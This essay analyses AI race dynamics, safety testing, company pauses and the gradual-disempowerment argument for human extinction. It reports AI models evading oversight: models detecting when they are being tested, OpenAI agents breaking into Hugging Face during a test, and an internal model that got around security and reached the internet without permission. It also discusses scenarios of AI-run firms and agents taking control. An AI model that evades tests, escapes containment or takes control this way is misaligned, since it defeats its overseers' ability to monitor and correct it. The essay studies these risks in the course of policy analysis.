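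Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people who liked gambling to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. People did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, after adjusting for who was ahead and the player's own previous choice.

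The evidence is weaker for the pattern that the paper's title refers to, in which players who fall behind take more risks. This pattern appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, but it is barely statistically significant there and loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead, if anything, chose Unsafe slightly more often. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the effects of the rival's last choice and of falling behind both narrowly miss significance. They warn that their main findings are exploratory and do not establish cause.

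A bigger problem is that every participant had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payments. Older contest experiments vary the competition, and according to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of them, people often take more risks when the winner takes most of the prize or when they are unlikely to win. The results depend on the details of the contest, though.

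The risk also fell only on the participant who took it, whereas a race that ended in extinction would kill careful developers and bystanders too. This difference could make developers either more or less cautious than the participants. People who gamble with their own winnings might be more careful with other people's lives. But a participant who always chose Safe could not suffer a setback whatever the rival did, while a careful developer may see little point in caution if a rival's system could kill everyone anyway.

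### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time. The human average was 56 percent, but people varied much more than copies of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar games, they found eleven patterns of play. Human players produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

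The best predictor of a player's choices also varied by model. It was the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the assigned level of risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when trailing and 63 percent when leading.

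It is doubtful that such choices reflect any understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Presenting the same game with a different story raised its share of Unsafe moves from zero to as much as a third. Larger models may follow the game better, but this experiment, like the human one, did not test play without a rival. It does suggest that if companies let AI agents make decisions about development, the choice of model and the wording of the instructions could matter as much as the competition.

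### Shorter safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed the shorter testing time on pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

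The timing fits the explanation that competition shortened testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT's success in late 2022 drew other companies into the market. But developers now have ready-made tests that did not exist for GPT-4, and they release models more often, so each tends to be a smaller step from the last. Some of the fall in testing time from months to days would probably have happened without rivals. The new tests and more frequent releases do not explain as easily why testers themselves thought the time was too short.

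Testers were still complaining in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting days where they had previously had weeks. The article links this to the race to bring models to market, but it also describes other causes. Large tests need a lot of expensive computing power, and outside groups often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. Models have also become better at detecting when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, blamed the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

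Chan's explanation would apply even to a company with no competitors, since it too could limit what outsiders see. Competition would make the problem worse by giving companies a reason to keep the tests short. So racing is probably one cause of the shorter tests, though nobody can say how much it contributed.

Time before release is also becoming a less useful measure of safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm while its developer was still training or testing it. For example, OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. To prevent this, a company would need to test models during training and contain them better, not just wait longer before release.

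### Promises that depend on rivals

The larger AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Some contain an exception for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 had a similar clause. The stated reason was that if another developer was already endangering the world, relaxing Anthropic's own safeguards would add only a little to the danger.

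That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use one company's model to design a weapon, a second model with the same abilities may not help them much. But each new system adds another chance of losing control. If two systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 9.75 percent. An exception that makes sense for misuse could therefore nearly double the risk of a loss of control.

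These clauses show that companies expect competition to make their promises harder to keep, but not that competition has made any company less safe. A company might never use its exception, or might use it as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment, made in its original 2023 framework, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises no longer made sense when competitors were pressing ahead. Time reported that the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

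In this case, Anthropic weakened a safety commitment and cited its rivals as justification. It may have had other motives. It also pointed to the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities and to a political climate hostile to regulation, and any company might want to escape a promise that was about to hurt its business. But most of that harm comes from competition. A company with no rivals would lose some months of revenue by pausing, while Anthropic could also lose its customers and its influence over the industry. I would be surprised if the risk of those losses had played no part. It remains uncertain whether dropping the promise changed Anthropic's behavior, because it delayed a model anyway nine months later.

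### Restraint in 2026

Competition does not rule out all caution. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without being forced to, and many employees of the leading AI companies asked for help in slowing down further.

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in case slowing down became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of Amodei and Kaplan, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

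The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Their testimony is useful because they see the pressure from the inside, but the claim is also convenient for a company's employees to believe because it places the responsibility on everyone else. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

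In a letter published in early September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and urged the laboratories to agree at once on a joint framework for pacing. On 12 September, Amodei warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI agents out of human control might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

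The companies' actions were more modest than these statements. OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times:

- After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it paused model training, according to Altman.
- In August, Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, one of its internal models had got around security measures and reached the internet without permission.

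Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January 2027, to give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

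*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reckoning, six weeks is also less than the usual gap, so a company with a three-month lead could pause that long and still be ahead. These pauses show that competition leaves some room for caution, especially after a frightening incident, but not what a company would do if the precautions it thought necessary took a year.

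In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts better staff and its rivals copy its practices to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the head of Anthropic, which benefits from the story. The mechanism would also work best for practices that job applicants can see from outside. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that when a safety-minded company leads, it speeds up the whole field.

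Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the meeting, and that the government was considering whether to make the agreement binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

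Seventeen days after the heads of four rival companies agreed that frontier development needed pacing, their companies signed the Accord, which did not limit its pace. Audits are much easier to accept than a limit, because they burden every signatory somewhat without requiring any of them to give up a lead. Another likely reason is that the government did not want a limit. Either way, the Accord is better evidence that competitors can agree on how to check their work than that they can agree to slow it down.

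### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspected the companies of self-interest. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. A limit on the pace of development could benefit the leading companies by making it harder for followers to catch up. Large firms can also afford expensive safety requirements more easily.

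There is some evidence for this. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an earlier industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and is among the cheapest ways for a competitor to catch up. Anthropic's stated concern was that authoritarian governments and criminals might misuse the results, but a crackdown would also protect its business. The companies also had political reasons to speak up. Berkowitz notes that elections were 51 days away, that members of Congress were demanding action, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. The companies may have seen an offer to slow down as the best way to avoid something worse.

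However, the companies have done better than Sacks expected, judged by his own test. OpenAI paused its most capable models eight days after his post, although an incident had forced it to, and Anthropic later delayed its next model though no law required it. A firm that only wanted to hold back its competitors would have little reason to restrain itself first. Still, six weeks is a short time to hold back a model, so the companies may have had mixed motives.

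The motive for a rule also matters less than its effect, because a rule can protect large companies and still make a catastrophe less likely. In most formal models of AI races, fewer competitors means less risk, so protecting incumbents could be part of how a slowdown worked. The public would face higher prices, and a handful of companies would gain power. Whether the slowdown is worth these downsides depends on how large the risk is, which Sacks and Amodei disagree about.

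### Fear of China

Much of the resistance to slowing down comes from concern about China. Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In his November essay he rejected a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so even if every American company agreed to slow down, they would have little time before Chinese companies caught up.

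This reasoning depends on what China would do with the time. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Berkowitz observes that nobody in China was having the same "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American companies, and Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. These observations are compatible, because a country can follow closely behind to sell useful products and avoid depending on foreigners without trying to be the first to build something smarter than people. But it is hard to tell from Washington which policy China is following, because both produce better models every few months.

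Rendall and colleagues describe the situation as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. If American leaders speed up out of fear of China, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to race after all. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The controls could lengthen the American lead and give companies more time to be careful, but Chinese leaders may see them as an attempt to win the race.

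The US and Chinese governments have cooperated to some extent. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline might keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

It is difficult to say how much the rivalry has weakened safety so far. The Trump administration has said that it wants to remove regulatory barriers to win the race, but it dislikes regulation in general and might have opposed binding rules even without a rival abroad. The effect on companies is somewhat clearer, because Amodei says that he wants to slow down and that Chinese competition limits how far he can.

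### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. People who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have less reason to cooperate and more reason to skimp on safety. Their rivals see this and respond, which starts a real race.

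American politicians now speak freely of an AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These examples don't show that the talk came before the race, because politicians would also talk this way if they had noticed a real one.

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a useful historical test because many Americans believed they were behind in a race that the United States was leading throughout. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, they became convinced that it was also pulling far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. US intelligence expected it to have hundreds within a few years, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories. John F. Kennedy made the gap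 an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, a new intelligence estimate, which drew on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at between 10 and 25.

By then, Kennedy had already sped up American missile production. The Soviet Union later built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. So a false belief about who was ahead helped speed up an arms race, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

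However, the United States kept building long after the photographs had disproved the gap, and it reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. The armed forces and Congress pressed for more missiles, and the wider hostility between the two countries added to the pressure. The two sides would probably have had an arms race even without talk of a missile gap, though perhaps a slower one.

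Satellites corrected the mistake within about four years. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to win could therefore last longer, and a developer might need only a few months to act on it.

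## The argument from lost economic power to lost survival

Ordinary business competition could cause economic displacement, Critch and Krueger's second condition, without a race between laboratories and even if every AI developer were careful. Critch and Krueger fear that most humans would be unable to "bid for the continued preservation of the human species" once they had nothing to trade that AI-run producers needed.

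Under full displacement, production would carry on whether or not most people worked or shopped. A country can have mass unemployment without reaching that point. If a third of all workers lost their jobs, the rest could still go on strike, and shops would still need customers. People on very low wages may also have more power than one would expect from their pay, since a garment factory stops when its machinists stay at home. Displacement also differs from inequality. If ten families owned everything but still needed cooks, drivers and soldiers, the rest of humanity would be poor but not displaced.

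Critch and Krueger think an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak, but would not threaten human survival unless the trend went further.

### The machine economy and the production web

In their scenario, the trend starts with autonomous corporations, which software runs without human managers or staff. Idealistic people might set them up to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Later ones might take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the others. If a group of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy by themselves, people could no longer influence them by refusing to work for them or buy from them.

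The machine economy as a whole might then be prepotent, even though nobody had decided to make it so. Its waste and use of resources would be hazardous to people by default, according to the human fragility argument. As an exception, Critch and Krueger allow that the leading corporations might agree to provide, or at least permit, something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons unrelated to what people produced.

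Critch told a fuller version of the story in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that fully automate those decisions gain an advantage, and their competitors have to do the same. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies.

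People do rather well at first. Redundant workers get generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, because the law judges companies by their effect on consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not preserving human life, people depend on the companies, whose facilities are well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

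Critch gives two more versions with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Competitive pressure to produce would likewise continue no matter which company took each step, so shutting down or correcting a single company might change very little.

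It is not obvious, however, why companies in this story would keep expanding production while their owners were running out of food. If each company's software served its shareholders, hungry shareholders would tell it to secure food, and every company would have reason to agree on limits. Perhaps boards would have given up checking their software's decisions to keep pace with faster rivals, each wishing that the others would stop. The catastrophe would then result from companies failing to agree with each other. That is coherent, but the failure would have to last for years while conditions visibly got worse, even though the companies would have very capable AI to help them negotiate.

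Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a blunter story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offered as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons, and become the majority of both customers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to change the outcome, and most of them starve within a few years after farming ends.

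### The argument in premises

The stories share an argument with four premises:

1. AI can do nearly all human work more cheaply than people can.
2. People with no labour to sell lose their bargaining power.
3. Firms and states that no longer need people stop serving them.
4. The machine economy's use of land, energy and air then makes the Earth unsurvivable.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of the second and third premises in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting, but also without trying, because an institution that depends on people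 will fail if it neglects them for long. We have never seen an economy or a state that could do without people, so it is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects us.

People and the economy depend on each other. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. If AI systems did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and production would gradually shift toward whatever it was spent on.

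States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly risks a revolt that its police may refuse to put down. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk to itself.

Kulveit and colleagues make a less familiar argument about culture. They describe ideas and customs as spreading from person to person, some because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Even the harmful ones have needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems created ideas and passed them on to each other, a destructive ideology could outlast the communities it ruined.

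Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against laws that protect them and on persuading the public that such laws are foolish. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as firms and governments keep choosing whatever is cheaper or more effective.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food even though the economy looks wealthy. Much of the evidence for the argument supports only relative disempowerment.

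### Can AI replace nearly all work?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power. The model separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

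People may still have jobs in this economy. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power would be put to more important uses. So the first premise could be false, with most people still going to work, and the second could still be true. If economic growth did not depend on their work, a strike would be an inconvenience at most.

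Workers' share of income can also shrink toward zero without making them poor. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays workers 60. If output grows to 10,000 and total pay to 120, workers are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 1.2 percent. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI.

Restrepo assumes that all kinds of work are about equally hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops this assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics and logic take relatively little. If automating some essential physical work would take too much computing power relative to the supply, people keep doing that work and earning a share of the income as the economy grows. They keep this share forever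 only if computing power stops growing or the work is impossible to automate.

If the machine economy still needed people to repair power lines, those people would have considerable bargaining power because they could bring it to a halt. But they would keep that power only while robots remained too clumsy or expensive to replace them, which is far from certain over several decades.

Some people will also prefer a human musician or hairdresser, however good the machines are. That preference could keep many people employed, but it gives those workers no leverage over AI-run producers, because their customers are other humans.

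### A job that does not pay for food

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because each can do the work for which it gives up least. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since an hour of typing would cost her an hour of legal fees. By the same reasoning, people should always be able to find useful work, even if machines are better at everything.

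The principle of comparative advantage does not determine how much people will earn. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of some kind of work for $0.50. No employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, so someone working eight hours a day would earn at most $4. If food and shelter cost $16 a day, that is a quarter of what the person needs to stay alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories.

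But the price of $0.50 may be too low. An employer who wants an hour of AI work has to outbid everyone else who could use the same computing power. The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. An AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so the human doctor gets the appointment. In the earlier example, if an hour of the AI system's work could earn $5 elsewhere, an employer would have to pay $5 for it, and a person could charge up to $5, which is enough to buy food.

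This reply works as long as computing power is scarce for reasons that don't also make food scarce. Smith accepts that if companies could turn ever more energy into computing power, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford to live. A wage of $5 an hour is not enough to live on if an hour's share of food and shelter has risen from $2 to $6. He thinks chips are the more likely bottleneck, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. If energy does become the bottleneck, he expects governments to tax AI owners or limit their use of energy and land. That remedy depends on governments still serving people, which contradicts the third premise.

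Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains how land could become the limit. Its argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output. With exponents invented for this example, the formula is:

output = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Here L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is 0.6 × A × K^0.3 × W^0.1 ÷ L^0.4. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall by only 37 percent. A 58 percent improvement in technology would then offset that remaining loss.

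Technology may therefore keep wages up for a long time, and Epoch AI's essay calls this plausible even after companies deploy AGI widely. But technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, the fixed supply of land pushes wages down.

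Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a lower limit on wages. When pay fell below what people needed to survive, some of them died, labour became scarcer, and pay recovered. AI workers would remove that limit by filling the vacancies, so wages could fall to the cost of running an AI system. Epoch AI's essay gives, as a guess, a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they do so within a century. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

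People displaced by AI could also work for each other. Farmers, builders and teachers traded before AI existed, and they could still do so alongside a more productive economy. Displacement would starve them only if they also lost the land, water and energy they need. AI owners could outbid them for these resources, a government could take their land, or pollution could ruin it. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on who owns resources and whether anyone enforces the owners' rights.

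### Living on capital

People who own enough land or shares in AI companies can live without wages. If everyone owned that much, humans would remain rich customers, and firms would have strong reason to serve them. Most people currently own too little for this, so if AI took their jobs, they would depend on the owners or on the state.

Ownership may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that it doesn't when technology is growing quickly. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs. Few of them starved, though, so the example is better evidence of relative decline than of destitution.

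Human owners could get richer while their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose they and autonomous firms start with equal wealth and both earn 10 percent a year. The firms reinvest everything, while the humans spend enough that their wealth grows by only 8 percent a year. After 50 years, the humans are about 47 times as rich as when they started, but their share of total wealth has fallen from half to 29 percent. They could buy far more of most things, but the firms might still outbid them for farmland.

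This example assumes that some firms belong to nobody, or that their owners no longer control them. If humans own all the firms, the firms' wealth is human wealth. Smith mentions the possibility that AI systems will demand ownership of their own means of production. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots gain legal rights after a public debate and then earn their own money. Legislatures could refuse to grant such rights, but it would be harder to prevent a situation in which people own companies on paper but can't follow what the companies are doing.

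Ownership by a small group would do little for everyone else's living standards, but it would make extinction less likely, because even a few very rich people need breathable air and would have the means to protect it. Critch and Krueger define displacement as happening to most humans, so extinction would also require the rest to lose their power or fail to use it.

### Taxes, rights and votes

A state could easily afford to support displaced people if the machine economy grew large, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If that economy produced $10 quadrillion a year, a tax of 0.8 percent would give each of 8 billion people $10,000 a year. Rising land prices might reduce what that money would buy, but a government could respond by reserving farmland.

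Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. A government that relies on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it could instead tax AI companies and hand out the proceeds, it would no longer need its citizens' work or cooperation. They would lose their economic leverage over the government and depend on it for their income.

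This is a good reason to worry about how states will behave, but losing one reason to look after people does not give anyone a reason to harm them. Many states spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners can vote, and they have children and grandchildren who care about them. The analogy is imperfect, because pensioners still have a working population to defend them, and those workers expect to retire too. But it shows that a group can keep receiving public money after it stops producing.

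Votes and legal rights protect people only if officials obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which elections continue while AI systems advise on policy, write the laws and run the police. Citizens would still choose their leaders, but those leaders might not understand the laws they signed. Machines that predict and suppress unrest might also take away mass protest, which people could fall back on in the past. And humans could lose their voting majority, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story once robots can vote.

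These dangers arise at different times. A country can decide early on that only humans may vote and that machines may not make arrests without a human order. Such rules are much easier to pass while the state still depends on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, but regard such measures mainly as stopgaps. Each measure gives up some of AI's economic value, so firms will try to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't.

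They also suggest AI delegates, systems that would faithfully represent individual people and keep up with an automated economy. A delegate could read a 3,000-page bill overnight, or find out that a proposed data centre would drain the local reservoir. This would help people who have rights or property but cannot keep track of them. It would do much less for people who have neither, because a delegate needs something to bargain with. Developers would also have to make systems that reliably serve the person they represent. Firms might still gain an advantage by using agents that spend no time consulting anyone.

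Still, faithful delegates would weaken the production web story considerably. If the boards of competing companies all want to slow down but cannot agree how, their delegates could negotiate an agreement much faster than the boards could. Whether the agreement held would depend partly on verification, as in a race between laboratories.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that would decide the outcome. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback loops in which one harm makes the next more likely. In his view, neither accounts for negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that slows or reverses it.

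Jedlička thinks the response would probably be conflict, because people who lose their livelihoods interpret what has happened, blame someone and organise. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. People whose income depends on AI companies could form an opposing bloc in favour of further automation. He thinks a struggle between these groups is far more likely than people quietly becoming irrelevant.

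He also doubts that events would take the same course everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps a firm grip on the economy, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules, so one might restrict automation while another embraces it. He adds that people may act long before AI can replace them, because they expect that it will. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that comes from anticipating advanced AI and then redirects the technology.

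Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist automation to lose out to those who don't, and they expect automated security forces to make revolt much harder. Jedlička objects that they treat conflict as marginal. He seems right about the early stages, when governments still need human police and companies still need human staff. His criticism is weaker later, when strikes would no longer halt production and machines would guard the factories.

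So the outcome depends partly on whether people become alarmed while they still have leverage. The production web story is a reason for pessimism, because its early years are pleasant, with cheap goods and generous retirement packages. But many people are already alarmed about AI, well before it has displaced most of them.

Differences between countries also offer less protection if the countries compete. In Critch's third version of the production web, strict countries give way because lax ones grow faster. A large bloc might be able to resist this pressure, particularly if it could feed and defend itself. Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that a government that crushed a revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

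### Poverty, loss of control and extinction

If wages fell below subsistence, a willing government could relieve the resulting poverty with regular payments. Permanent loss of control is more serious, but it need not involve poverty. Sienicki and Sienicki say that humans could remain numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. The loss would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain that influence. Dependence on machines does not prove that they have none, since people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

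Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in itself. Critch and Krueger's narrower definition does not, so their argument must show that disempowerment leads to extinction. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch estimated in 2024 an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050.

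That estimate requires a lot of confidence in every premise. If each of the four premises had the same probability given the ones before it, that probability would have to be about 84 percent for the total to be 50 percent. At 60 percent each, the total would be 13 percent. The first premise might be 84 percent likely over a long enough period. A figure that high is hard to justify for the third, because people have years to pass laws, acquire shares or revolt, and for the fourth, because it requires every surviving owner and government to fail as well.

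The economic part of the argument makes a strong case that people's share of income and influence would shrink if machines became cheaper workers than humans. It makes a weaker case that this loss would be permanent, because that depends on whether people act before they lose their leverage. Economics alone cannot establish that humans would go extinct, since some communities could keep their farmland even if most countries gave theirs up. However, a machine economy could still kill those communities if it changed the atmosphere or climate beyond what humans can survive.

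## Evidence on jobs, wages and political influence

People lose their economic bargaining power only if AI takes over most of their work, and the employment figures for late 2026 show nothing close to that. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, so it slightly overstates the health of the economy. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than before.

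AI may not have caused the job loss. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slow hiring to high interest rates and inflation, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. A loss of 6,000 jobs is also well within the margin of error for a single month.

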